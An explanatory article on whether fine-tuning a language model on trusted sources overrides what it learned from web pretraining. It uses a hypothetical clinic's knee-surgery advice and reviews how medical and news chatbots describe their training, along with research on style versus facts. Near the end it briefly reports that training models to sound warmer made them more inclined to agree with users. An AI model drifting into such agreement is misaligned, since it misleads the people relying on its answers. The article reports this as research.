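# Whether fine-tuning on trusted sources overrides what a language model learned in pretraining

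## Pretraining, fine-tuning and what "trained on reputable sources" can mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first pretrain it on a huge body of text, most of it from the web, and this is by far the largest stage of training. Fine-tuning is any later training on a smaller, chosen set of texts or examples. When a developer says that a medical or news model was "trained on reputable sources", the developer usually means only the fine-tuning, and sometimes means only that the model is connected to a search engine, which involves no training at all. One has to test whether the later material displaces what the model already learned from the web.

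A hypothetical clinic downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify, and fine-tunes it on 20,000 current treatment guidelines. Most of the guidelines agree with advice already on the web or cover topics that rarely appear there, but twelve reverse advice that is still common online. One of the twelve, also hypothetical, recommends that patients walk on the leg the day after a knee operation, while older web pages recommend keeping weight off it for six weeks. The clinic can truthfully tell its doctors that the model was trained on current guidelines, but the doctors still don't know which advice it will give about the knee.

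### How predicting the next token puts facts into the weights

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its predictions, and before pretraining they are random. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program looks up the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, at that position is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Averaged over a text of *T* tokens, the loss is

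L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ ln p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for all the weights together and x_t for the token at position *t*. The program then calculates, for each weight, which direction would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), with η setting the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The model learns facts because text is hard to predict without them, though the program never stores them as separate entries. Anyone who knows English can guess "weeks" after "keep weight off the leg for six", but guessing "six" requires some knowledge of the operation. Many small updates, from many differently worded pages, adjust the weights so that mentioning the operation raises the probability of "six weeks". Knowledge in the weights is whatever a model can state or use without being given a document.

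The formula does not measure whether the text is true. Suppose that 90 of every 100 web pages on the operation give the old advice and 10 give the new, in otherwise similar wording. If the model assigns probability *p* to the old advice, its average loss at that point is −0.9 ln *p* − 0.1 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.9, so the best predictor matches the proportions in the training text. Context can shift these probabilities, since a prompt that reads like a recent surgical paper resembles different pages from one that reads like a patient forum. Where the training text gives little guidance, the model spreads its probability across more completions. Uri Alon, then a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Jennings for a 2023 Forbes profile of the medical AI company OpenEvidence that models tend to go wrong when "many different completions [are] equally probable".

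### What the later stages change

Continued pretraining is fine-tuning an already trained base model on plain documents, usually from one domain, with the same loss as before. The clinic would train the model on its guidelines as running text. The loss would then measure only how well the model predicts the guidelines. It has no term for the old web pages, so training neither directly removes the six-week advice nor protects the rest of what the model learned. The old advice weakens only to the extent that making the guidelines' wording more probable also makes the older wording less probable. This happens within a single sentence, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, but it may not happen when a question is worded differently or when a recovery plan relies on one piece of advice or the other without stating it.

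Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. Developers usually compute the loss only on the answer tokens. This training helps turn a text predictor into an assistant that responds to questions, and many open-weight models come in a version that has already had it. The clinic's staff, or another language model, could write a few questions and answers for each guideline. How much the model learned about knees would then depend partly on which questions were included.

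LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to do either kind of training with fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed, adds two thin matrices, B and A, alongside a weight matrix W, and trains only those two. The model then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 numbers, under 1 percent as many. Removing BA restores the base model exactly. The tuned model therefore still contains everything W holds from training on web text, and the added matrices have to counteract it wherever the two conflict.

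The amounts of text differ enormously:

| Method | What the model reads | Typical amount | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly web pages, with books and code | Trillions of tokens | All weights, from a random start |
| Continued pretraining | Plain documents from one domain | Millions to billions of tokens | All weights, or small added matrices with LoRA |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with the desired answers | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples | All weights, or small added matrices with LoRA |
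| Retrieval | Documents fetched for one question | Often a few thousand tokens per question | No weights |

Meta pretrained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. If the clinic's guidelines average 7,000 tokens, all 20,000 come to 140 million tokens, roughly one for every 100,000 in Llama 3's pretraining data. The twelve reversals come to 84,000 tokens. These ratios alone don't determine whether fine-tuning will override pretraining, because the guidelines come last, the program can go over them several times, and the web may hold only a few hundred pages on this particular operation. The number of times the specific claim appears in the training data probably predicts the result better than the size of the whole corpus does.

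### Four readings of the claim

The strictest meaning of "trained on reputable sources" is that the developer pretrained the model on those sources alone, which leaves no earlier web text to override. The difficulty is getting enough text. Jennings reported that OpenEvidence searched a pool of more than 35 million journal articles. At a generous estimate of 6,000 tokens each, that would make 210 billion tokens, about a seventieth of Llama 3's training data. A developer could pretrain a small model on that much, but the clinic's 140 million tokens would not produce a usable assistant. Web content can also easily get in by accident, if the developer uses a web-trained model to write practice questions from the sources. Even a corpus with no web content can be out of date, because a journal's archive still contains advice that the journal later helped to overturn.

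More often the developer has taken a web-trained base model and continued its pretraining on the sources. The weights start with everything the model learned from the web, and the new training changes that more where the documents contradict it often and directly than where they don't address it. The clinic's guidelines, for example, cover treatment in detail but don't mention the patient forums where the old knee advice still circulates.

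The phrase may also describe supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the sources. Here too, the model retains what it learned from web text in pretraining. The examples cover only the questions their writers asked, so the model answers any other question from a mixture of what it learned in pretraining and what it generalised from the examples. It may therefore give advice from the web in the tone of a guideline.

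In retrieval, the developer keeps the sources in a searchable store instead of training the model on them. When a user asks something, the system looks for the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. The weights don't change, so the model keeps what it learned from web text in pretraining. It needs that earlier learning to understand the question and the passages, but it can also use it, without being asked, to fill gaps in the passages. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, told Jennings that this was answering "with an open book, as opposed to a closed book". Alon cautioned in the same profile that even people make mistakes when they answer from documents in front of them.

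With retrieval, a clinic can replace a guideline in the document store and the next answer can use the new version, whereas replacing a fact in the model's weights takes more training. Nadler put the delay for new journal articles at about 24 hours. Retrieval also makes the language model interchangeable. Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, runs a chatbot called Rai that answers from Rappler's own published stories, and its makers told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that they had built it "on top of existing LLMs" and could move it to others if they needed to. Anyone with access to such a system can switch off the document store and ask a question again to see what the model can answer correctly from its weights alone.

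Developers often combine these methods in one product. Statements about the training can be inclusion claims, that the model was trained on certain sources, or exclusion claims, that it was trained on nothing else. Pretraining, continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning can all make an inclusion claim true, and so can an ordinary web crawl that happens to contain some open-access journals. For the model as a whole, only pretraining on the sources alone can make an exclusion claim true. A single document can prove an inclusion claim, but proving an exclusion claim requires knowing everything the model was trained on, including any data another company chose. Most developers have never published their training data in full, though some laws now require summaries.

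Retrieval systems can cause further confusion. A company may accurately say that its answers draw only on vetted articles, meaning that its search returns nothing else. "Only" then describes the documents the system searches, not the text the model was trained on before search was added.

### How current products word it

OpenEvidence offers a question-answering service that, by the company's estimate, about 40 percent of American physicians use. Journalists mostly describe it in terms of training. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, calls it a large language model "trained on medical literature", and Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* describes training on "peer-reviewed content from its partner publishers". Both are claims about what the training data included. LA Weekly's *Information Overload, The Real Risk in Modern Medicine with Daniel Nadler* makes the much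 stronger claim that it was "trained exclusively on peer-reviewed medical literature", which would rule out all other training data.

Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), however, call OpenEvidence "a retrieval-augmented clinical AI tool" in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, and a systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, describes it similarly. Lotan and colleagues gave it 150 standardised prompts, checked all 4,979 references it returned, and confirmed none as fabricated. This is roughly what one would expect of a system that looks up its papers, since language models that cite from memory are prone to inventing references. But Lotan and colleagues did not examine whether the references supported the answers, so the study does not show how much of any answer came from the papers and how much from the model's weights.

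The company's own statements are not equally clear about whether it trains its models on journal content. When it signed its agreement with the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenEvidence (2025) announced that the journals' content from 1990 onward would be provided "to inform answers delivered on the OpenEvidence platform", which could mean retrieval, training or both. The trade publication Medical Economics reported the deal under the headline *Clinical AI platform to be trained on 30 years of NEJM archives*. A month after the announcement, in Sequoia Capital's *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, an interview by one of the company's investors, Nadler said that the product was "trained on the full text" of the journal and that no material from the open web enters "the OpenEvidence models that we train". Asked whether the product was a wrapper around GPT-3 or GPT-4,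 he described an early bet on small models "overtrained on in-domain data", which at first was public-domain material from American health agencies.

In the interview, Nadler mixes retrieval with training data. He begins with rival companies whose systems were "doing retrieval across the public internet" and within a few sentences is discussing what "goes into the training data". He then says that OpenEvidence's models have no connection to the internet, but a model that can't access the internet when it answers may still have been pretrained on web pages. His exclusion claim is also limited to the models "that we train", and he doesn't say whether the company trained them from random weights or started from someone else's base model, or whether other models also help write the answers.

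The two descriptions can both be true, and another page by the same investor, Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with OpenEvidence*, states that the platform searches 35 million publications and "is trained on" the journal. Retrieval is better documented than training. Nadler described it in 2023, outside researchers describe it now, and a recent licence, announced in *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026), covers content that physicians can "retrieve and cite". The public evidence that no web text shaped the weights is Nadler's word, which dates from before the current models. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that the company unveiled three new production models that September, but test scores don't show what text a model was trained on.

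In November 2026 OpenEvidence's technology reached the general public through the Apple Health AI Usage Study, an iPhone app open to up to 200,000 participants. Apple's press release describes OpenEvidence as a platform that "generates answers using medical information from established sources", with linked citations that "ground each response", but makes no claim about what the model was trained on. It mentions training only to say that participants' study data will not be used to train AI models. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) says that the app answers "only using trusted medical research" and that OpenEvidence is "trained on sources like medical journals". It also reports that Apple uses its own technology to put the research into plain language. If that technology is a language model, what participants read also depends on a second model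 with its own training history.

A company can make a strong claim about its chatbot's sources without training the chatbot on them. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, launched a chatbot called NewsGuard AI in June 2026. On its product page, NewsGuard promises responses "drawn exclusively from 12,000 news and information sources" that its journalists have vetted, and says the chatbot "does not train on publisher content". "Exclusively" therefore refers to the articles used for each answer. In its launch announcement, NewsGuard (2026) also says that its journalists "trained NewsGuard AI with 41 editorial safeguards", such as citing a source for every fact. But elsewhere NewsGuard refers to "strict editorial instructions", so "trained" may only mean that the chatbot was given instructions in a prompt.

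NewsGuard's announcement contrasts the chatbot with leading models "trained on everything on the internet", but NewsGuard does not name the model that writes its own chatbot's answers. A fluent general-purpose model was almost certainly trained on a great deal of the web. NewsGuard nonetheless promises that "no hoaxes being peddled by Russian or Chinese disinformation networks" will get into the answers. It relies on its choice of sources and on a catalogue of 64,000 debunked claims used in generating answers. This may work well. In an earlier experiment, NewsGuard used two of its data sets with commercially available language models and reported that this "completely eliminated" false claims when it asked about a set of Russian influence stories. The data sets gave the models better material to draw on, for topics NewsGuard had prepared for, without removing what they had learned in pretraining.

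### What counts as override

The clinic therefore needs to know whether the model gives the new advice instead of the old, not only whether it was trained on the guidelines. Fine-tuning has overridden an old claim if the model uses the new one when asked directly, when a task depends on it indirectly and when a user challenges it, all without a supporting document in the prompt.

A direct question asks for the fact itself, such as when a patient may put weight on the leg after this operation. An indirect question depends on the fact without asking for it, as when a doctor requests a discharge plan or asks when a patient who works standing up can return to her job. A model that recites the new guideline correctly may still recommend six weeks on crutches in these cases. In a challenge, the doctor replies that a colleague has always told patients to wait six weeks, and asks whether the model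 is sure. If the model apologises and returns to the old advice, fine-tuning added the new guideline without overriding the old one.

Each test needs a comparison with the base model. If the base model already recommended walking the next day because its pretraining data included newer web pages, a correct answer after fine-tuning is not evidence that fine-tuning overrode pretraining. The clinic also has to ask specifically about the twelve reversals. They are 0.06 percent of its guidelines, so a random sample of 200 guidelines has about an 89 percent chance of containing none of them. A model could answer every question from such a sample correctly and still recommend crutches to every knee patient.

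## Whether a small fine-tuning set changes facts or only style

After training on its 20,000 guidelines, the clinic's model will probably write like a guideline, in clipped sentences with phrases such as "weight-bearing as tolerated". The clinic's doctors could easily conclude from this that it has also dropped the six-week advice. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how much a small fine-tuning set changes beyond style, and about how to measure it.

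### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Alignment is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A base model has trained on forum posts, textbooks and advertisements, and can continue a question in the style of any of them. According to the hypothesis, fine-tuning mostly determines which style the model uses.

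"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea that fine-tuning mainly teaches style by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of these examples came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases and Bard's in 58 percent. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a same-sized model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

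So 1,000 examples can produce a good assistant. The experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge, because Zhou and colleagues did not try to teach the model any particular fact, and a crowd worker comparing two travel itineraries may well prefer a fluent one that contains a mistake. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found this problem in models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human evaluators liked their confident, well-structured prose, but the models were less factual than ChatGPT. Broad imitation data did not improve their scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, though examples written specifically for that test closed much of the gap with ChatGPT.

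### Scoring answers as right or wrong

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of examples and scored them on tasks with definite answers. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law. They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Errors of format had mostly gone after 100 examples, whereas errors of reasoning kept falling as the training set grew to its full size, 7,500 problems for school mathematics. (They also report that reasoning errors tracked total errors more closely than format errors did. In mathematics the difference is small, an r² of 0.98 against 0.93, over only four stages of training.)

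A judge who compares answers for overall quality without an answer key can favour the less accurate model most of the time. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers for overall quality, it rated the LIMA copy's better 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics copy's better 0.24 percent of the time.

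They also tried to teach new facts, which the LIMA experiment had not. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff and wrote two questions for each. A direct question asked for the fact itself, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a follow-up required a further step, such as who that artist's father is. They trained the model only on the direct questions and their answers. Its score on those rose from 8 to 65 percent, mostly through memorisation, since it was tested on the same questions. Its score on the follow-up questions rose from 12 to 37 percent. A copy first trained in multi-step reasoning on older facts improved from 27 to 55 percent on the follow-ups. Training the base model on the events as plain text raised its follow-up score to only 16 percent.

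Fine-tuning can add facts, and a model can use some of them, which rules out the absolute form of the hypothesis, at least for facts. A strong version survives for skills in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which holds that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *LittleLearner* by pretraining a 5-billion-parameter model only on text suitable for American elementary schools. Later training improved the model's elementary mathematics but barely helped with more advanced problems, even when the practice questions included advanced ones. A control model pretrained on unfiltered text gained much more from the same practice.

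Li and colleagues used those advanced questions in a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers among those the model already produces. They did not give the model worked solutions or textbook passages on the advanced material at that stage, so the result is evidence about whether practice creates a missing skill and doesn't show that the model would have failed to memorise a new date.

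### Separating what a model represents from what it answers

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. In its last step, a language model multiplies its internal state, a list of numbers summarising the text so far, by a matrix that gives every possible next token a score. Chen and colleagues froze everything in a base LLaMA 2 model except this matrix, then trained an adjustment to it until the base model's next-token probabilities matched those of the aligned chat version as closely as they could. The adjustment can change which token the model picks from a given internal state, but not how the earlier layers process the question. The researchers call whatever the adjustment can reproduce "superficial knowledge".

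This was enough to reproduce the whole improvement on tests of safety and toxicity, but on average only 58 percent of the improvement in mathematics and 78 percent of the improvement in truthfulness. In one example, the adjusted model set out a shopping problem in neat steps and got all three subtotals right, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. The fully aligned model used the same layout and got the sum right.

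The truthfulness figure is a reason for buyers of a "trusted sources" model to be cautious. TruthfulQA uses questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions, and most of the gain came without any change to the layers that process the question. The base model apparently already had the information to answer many of these questions better. Part of a rise in factual accuracy after fine-tuning may likewise come from information the model already had rather than from new facts in the sources.

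In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied this possibility by comparing models' answers with what probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, could extract. For statements containing a negation, probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, yet two of these models answered "False" almost every time. Supervised fine-tuning largely or completely corrected their answers. For plain statements on assorted facts, the base models' answers were already close to what the probes could extract, and post-training mostly changed them little. In Laubrock's account, post-training helped when a model represented the knowledge but didn't use it in its answers, not when it lacked the knowledge.

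In the two models where Laubrock combined layers from before and after fine-tuning, the repair lay in the middle of the network, not only in the last step. Chen and colleagues' adjustment could not have reached it there. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) likewise reports that post-training leaves facts stored in the same places but adapts how the model represents them and develops some new representations.

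The clinic's base model may have been pretrained on both pieces of knee advice. If so, fine-tuning might only need to change which one the model gives. That would be a real change in its advice, even though it added no new fact. Laubrock's judgments about true and false statements make this plausible, but he did not test it on competing recommendations.

### Redefining the hypothesis through task complexity

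By 2026, people on both sides of the debate were using "knowledge", "capability" and "superficial" in different senses. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaced these words with a length in bits.

They begin with a task *T*, which consists of possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. A program *P* has an average score on the task. For a target score δ, the complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

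C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

A program for school mathematics would have to contain its own information about English and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. If the program can use a model's weights θ without counting their length, the shortest one that reaches the target has length C(T_δ | θ). It only has to contain whatever must be added to the model to reach the target, such as a prompt, some training examples or a few extra weights. The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task at that score. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small for many tasks of practical interest.

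Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones. They compressed prompts, small training sets and LoRA matrices, and recorded each program's length and performance. The length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit on the true complexity. The pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on school mathematics without such a program. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3's score to 72.2 percent.

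Comparing program lengths settles several earlier disputes, mostly by showing that the two sides were measuring different things. Supporters of the hypothesis had pointed to the small number of examples, the small number of changed weights, or the success of prompting alone. Each of these is a way to write a short program, so one can compare their lengths. Raghavendra and colleagues found that more examples keep helping, but this no longer contradicts the hypothesis, because a higher target score may need a longer program. Chen and colleagues' final-layer adjustment is a poor measure of depth because it takes very many numbers to store and still scores far below other methods of similar length. Its failure to learn all of the mathematics therefore doesn't show that learning the mathematics requires a lot of new information.

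How superficial adaptation looks still depends on the target score. SmolLM3, the smallest model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score from the pretrained weights. When the starting point was the version its developers had already turned into an assistant, a program of 10,000 bits was enough to get nearly all the available performance, though the developers had trained that version on training problems from the same benchmark.

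Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, none of which requires the model to learn new facts. Their definition can also be applied to facts. If a model has no basis for guessing *N* unrelated facts, each with *k* equally likely values, any program that supplies them all needs about *N* log₂ *k* bits. Three-digit figures take about 10 bits each, so 4,358 bits could hold some 437 of them and nothing else. Instructions for solving school mathematics can be short because the model already has most of what it needs, but a list of new dosages can't be short because it must include every value.

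The clinic's twelve reversals are a special case. If the base model already represents both the old and the new advice, choosing between them takes one bit per reversal, or twelve bits in all, plus the bits needed to specify where the choices apply. In theory, that is even less than a style of writing might need. But even if a short program for these changes exists, training on ordinary documents may not find it. Finding out whether it does requires looking at experiments with real fine-tuning sets.

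### Teaching tone and teaching facts to the same model

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran the most direct comparison of fine-tuning on style and on facts. They taught Gemini 1.5 Pro a tone of voice and, separately, recent events, each time using LoRA and 40 passes over the training text.

| | Tone | Events of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 500 to 700 short chats, all in one of ten tones | Full text of 259 Wikipedia articles on weather and sport |
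| What the model had to learn | One manner of answering | Hundreds of facts, many of them numbers |
| Test | New prompts of the same kind | Exam questions about the articles |
| Result | 96.3 percent of answers matched to the right tone | 11 percent of answers correct |

The tone test used ten models, each trained to write in a different tone, such as formal, sarcastic or melancholic. All ten were given the same prompt, and another Gemini model had to match the answers to the tones. Random matching would get one in ten right on average (the paper gives 30 percent, which appears to be a mistake). A typical question about events was what heat index weather stations had recorded at Iba, in the Philippines, on 28 April 2024.

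Zhao and colleagues pointed out that the two experiments differ in several ways, so the result supports the view that fine-tuning teaches style and not facts less strongly than it seems to. The tone data consisted of questions and answers, like the test, while the events were presented in articles. Learning a tone also takes very little information (about 5 bits, by their estimate) and involves no figures.

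The researchers separately varied the number and type of facts, their subjects and the format of the training text. Each dataset contained 20, 200 or 4,000 invented facts, which were numerical ("issued 317 yellow cards"), categorical or about emotions. The facts concerned real people, species or companies, fictional ones, or a persona for the model to adopt, such as a park ranger. The training text took the form of question-and-answer pairs, longer conversations, role-play, Wikipedia-style articles or worked reasoning. They describe this as nearly 4,000 experiments, meaning about 700 fine-tuned models with six tests each. They kept only test questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five when the information was in its prompt, so that a failure after fine-tuning could not be explained just by the question being too hard.

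The format of the training text made a large difference. Question-and-answer pairs gave the best or nearly the best results on every kind of test except reasoning, and with 20 facts the best combinations exceeded 90 percent. Articles did poorly throughout, although each format had about the same amount of text per fact. Models trained on question-and-answer pairs were even better at filling blanks in Wikipedia-style articles than models trained on such articles. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It (2026)* similarly distinguishes between learning a fact and being able to retrieve it for a given form of request. Format matters to the clinic because its guidelines are articles, and turning them into better training material is a separate job.

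The models had more trouble with numbers than with categories. They usually got the order of magnitude right but the exact figure wrong. For example, one answered that a campaign had 912 donors instead of 578. Zhao and colleagues had no convincing explanation for this. The pattern is a problem for a medical model, because a wrong dose of the right order of magnitude looks much more believable than an absurd one.

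The number of facts also affected accuracy. When it rose from 20 to 4,000, accuracy fell roughly as a power law, even though the training text grew in proportion and the number of passes increased. Whether the facts concerned the outside world or the persona the model was to adopt made no significant difference.

### Whether style and facts differ in kind

From these results, Zhao and colleagues argue that teaching a style and teaching a fact are the same sort of thing. One can move from style to fact in small steps: writing in British English, writing as a British person would, speaking as an athlete who plays for England, speaking as if England had won the World Cup, and finally knowing that England won. The task doesn't obviously change from style to knowledge at any step. They think facts are hard to teach because they tend to come in large numbers, in articles and with figures in them.

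The finding about personas supports part of this, since a fact about the park ranger is about as hard to learn as a fact about a jellyfish. But most facts about a persona, such as how many miles of trail the ranger knows, aren't matters of style, so the comparison doesn't show that a tone of voice is as hard to learn as a fact. The persona data was also always role-play. The emotional facts were the closest thing to style in the large experiment, and they were at least as easy to learn as the categorical ones, which fits a continuum but doesn't prove it.

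A better reason to accept the continuum is that it explains why models learn tone so easily. The hundreds of chats in the sarcastic dataset all train the same habit, so they push the weights in a shared direction. A particular heat index may appear in only one sentence, and learning the other figures doesn't help the model guess it. Repetition would explain much of the gap between learning tone and learning facts, even if the two don't differ in kind.

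*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) provides a recent example, though the study was designed for another purpose. It fine-tuned three small assistant models on 9,600 factual question-and-answer pairs, in 300 updates of 32 pairs, so the models saw each pair once. The models' median answer to general instructions shrank from 190 words to 20, while accuracy on reworded questions about the new facts rose by only about 15 percentage points. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. Style may have changed more than knowledge because nearly every training answer was short, while perhaps only one or two examples taught any given fact.

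The weakest step in the argument is the last one, which infers that a model knows England won because it speaks as if England had. Someone who knows the result will also use it when asked which teams have won the trophy, or who is likely to be on a commemorative stamp. Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of use with questions that needed a learned fact as one step in the reasoning. Accuracy was low, even when the models could state the fact on request, and practice on reasoning examples helped but did not solve the problem. By the standard of override set out earlier, the models were often closer to reciting the facts than to knowing them. This may still be a difference of degree, but it matters when a doctor asks for a discharge plan, because the model has to apply the facts to write one.

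The experiments also don't test whether fine-tuning can override earlier knowledge. Zhao and colleagues wanted to study learning in isolation, so they chose obscure subjects and checked that the invented facts did not contradict well-known ones. The clinic, however, has to replace advice that may have appeared hundreds of times in the model's pretraining data. Teaching a model new facts about a little-known referee doesn't show that the same method can replace such advice, which is probably harder.

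The study's scale is also limited. Zhao and colleagues set out to study fine-tuning on 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Their 20-fact datasets, at about 200,000 characters, are within that range, but the 4,000-fact datasets would come to some 10 million tokens at the same rate per fact. The clinic's 140 million tokens amount to continued pretraining, where Zhao and colleagues expect different trends. Google has since replaced Gemini 1.5 with newer models, which may learn better from the same text, so the exact figures may be out of date. The effect of repetition should still carry over, because it results from how training adds up many small updates.

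### Checking facts separately from tone

Fine-tuning can change a model's tone and vocabulary almost completely without changing the facts it states. A model tuned on Victorian books, for instance, may express modern ideas in Victorian spelling. The clinic can test for this by prompting the base model to write in guideline style and asking both models the same knee questions. If they give the same advice, the test provides no evidence that fine-tuning changed anything except the writing.

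The graders should compare each answer with a key that records only the advice, such as when the patient may put weight on the leg. They shouldn't rate which answer seems more professional, since that kind of judgment favoured the model that was worse at mathematics in Raghavendra and colleagues' test. They should also run the check after training meant to change only style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models became less reliable and more inclined to agree with the user after training on answers rewritten only to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve every factual detail.

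## Preparing a corpus so that the model learns its facts

Most of the clinic's 20,000 guidelines do not contradict anything the model learned from the web, but many contain facts that were rare or absent in its pretraining data, such as the dose of a recent drug for a rare kidney disease. Training repeatedly on the guidelines as running text until the loss stops falling often works badly, because a low loss on a document only means that the model can continue the document's own sentences.

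### Why a memorised sentence may not answer a question

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, always giving the birth date first and the employer and place of work last. They trained small models on the biographies from random weights, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked the same questions about the other half. The models had memorised the biographies, predicting the first token of each fact more than 99 percent of the time. But they answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the other half correctly, and did fairly well only on birth dates. Larger models trained on every biography 1,350 times also failed.

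To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes like Laubrock's to read each fact from a model's internal state at different points in a biography. Just before the birth date, the probe for the employer was correct about 1 percent of the time, no better than guessing. It became almost perfect only at the word before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned that someone born on a certain day, who studied a certain subject at a certain university, worked at a certain company. A question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply those other details.

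Five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled, raised accuracy from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. Five wordings with the sentences in a fixed order reached 41 percent, while the same six sentences in five different orders reached 70 percent. The clinic should worry about this because guidelines tend to follow a template. If the dose always comes after the age limits and the warnings, the model may associate the dose with the warnings instead of the drug.

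Two other results could save the clinic some rewriting. Rewriting the biographies of some people also improved the answers about people with only one biography. And when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the original training, accuracy reached 86.6 percent even with a single biography per person, so training on guidelines and questions together is probably better than training on one after the other. But their models were trained only on biographies and questions about them. A model trained on web text has already been trained on facts in many different orders and may learn better from a single new document.

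### The order and form of the training text

Rewording a fact doesn't help the model answer every question about it if each version mentions the same thing first. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, with 30 wordings of each. When every wording went from the description to the name ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), the model could name the person from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. Models can easily reverse the original sentence when it is in the prompt, so the problem is in what training leaves in the weights.

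The loss function explains much of this. A sentence that names the music before the composer trains the model to predict the composer from the music, but not the reverse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation by hiding parts of each training sentence and training a model to restore them. Gemma 3 4B then answered 45 percent of reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, the score fell to zero. Even the successful models appeared to store the two directions of a fact separately.

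A guideline that names the operation first and then the rule can teach the model when a patient may walk after that operation. For the model to answer a doctor who asks which operations allow walking the next day, the clinic also has to write text that states the rule first and then names the operations.

The form of a request can matter even when the order stays the same. In an October 2026 experiment, *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* trained two copies of a small model in two stages. In the first stage, one copy learned 1,000 invented capitals only as statements, while the other saw the same capitals as statements, questions, commands, dialogue and labelled entries. In the second stage, both learned 1,000 new capitals as statements and could then complete those statements almost perfectly. But when the prompt was a list entry ("- Capital of X:"), a format neither had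 seen in training, the first copy was right 0 percent of the time and the second 97.7 percent. The first copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the new capitals.

The earlier practice helped even when it covered a different topic or taught wrong answers. The list-entry score was 90 percent after practice on currencies and 64 percent after practice on wrong capitals. The facts were already in the first copy's weights, since accuracy rose from 0 to 96 percent when the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from a prompt that worked.

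The clinic has reason to start from an assistant model, since most have already been trained on many kinds of request, or to mix general questions and answers into its training text, but neither guarantees success. In the study, varied training raised accuracy on "X's capital is" only from 4 to 17 percent, and the models were far smaller than a typical medical assistant.

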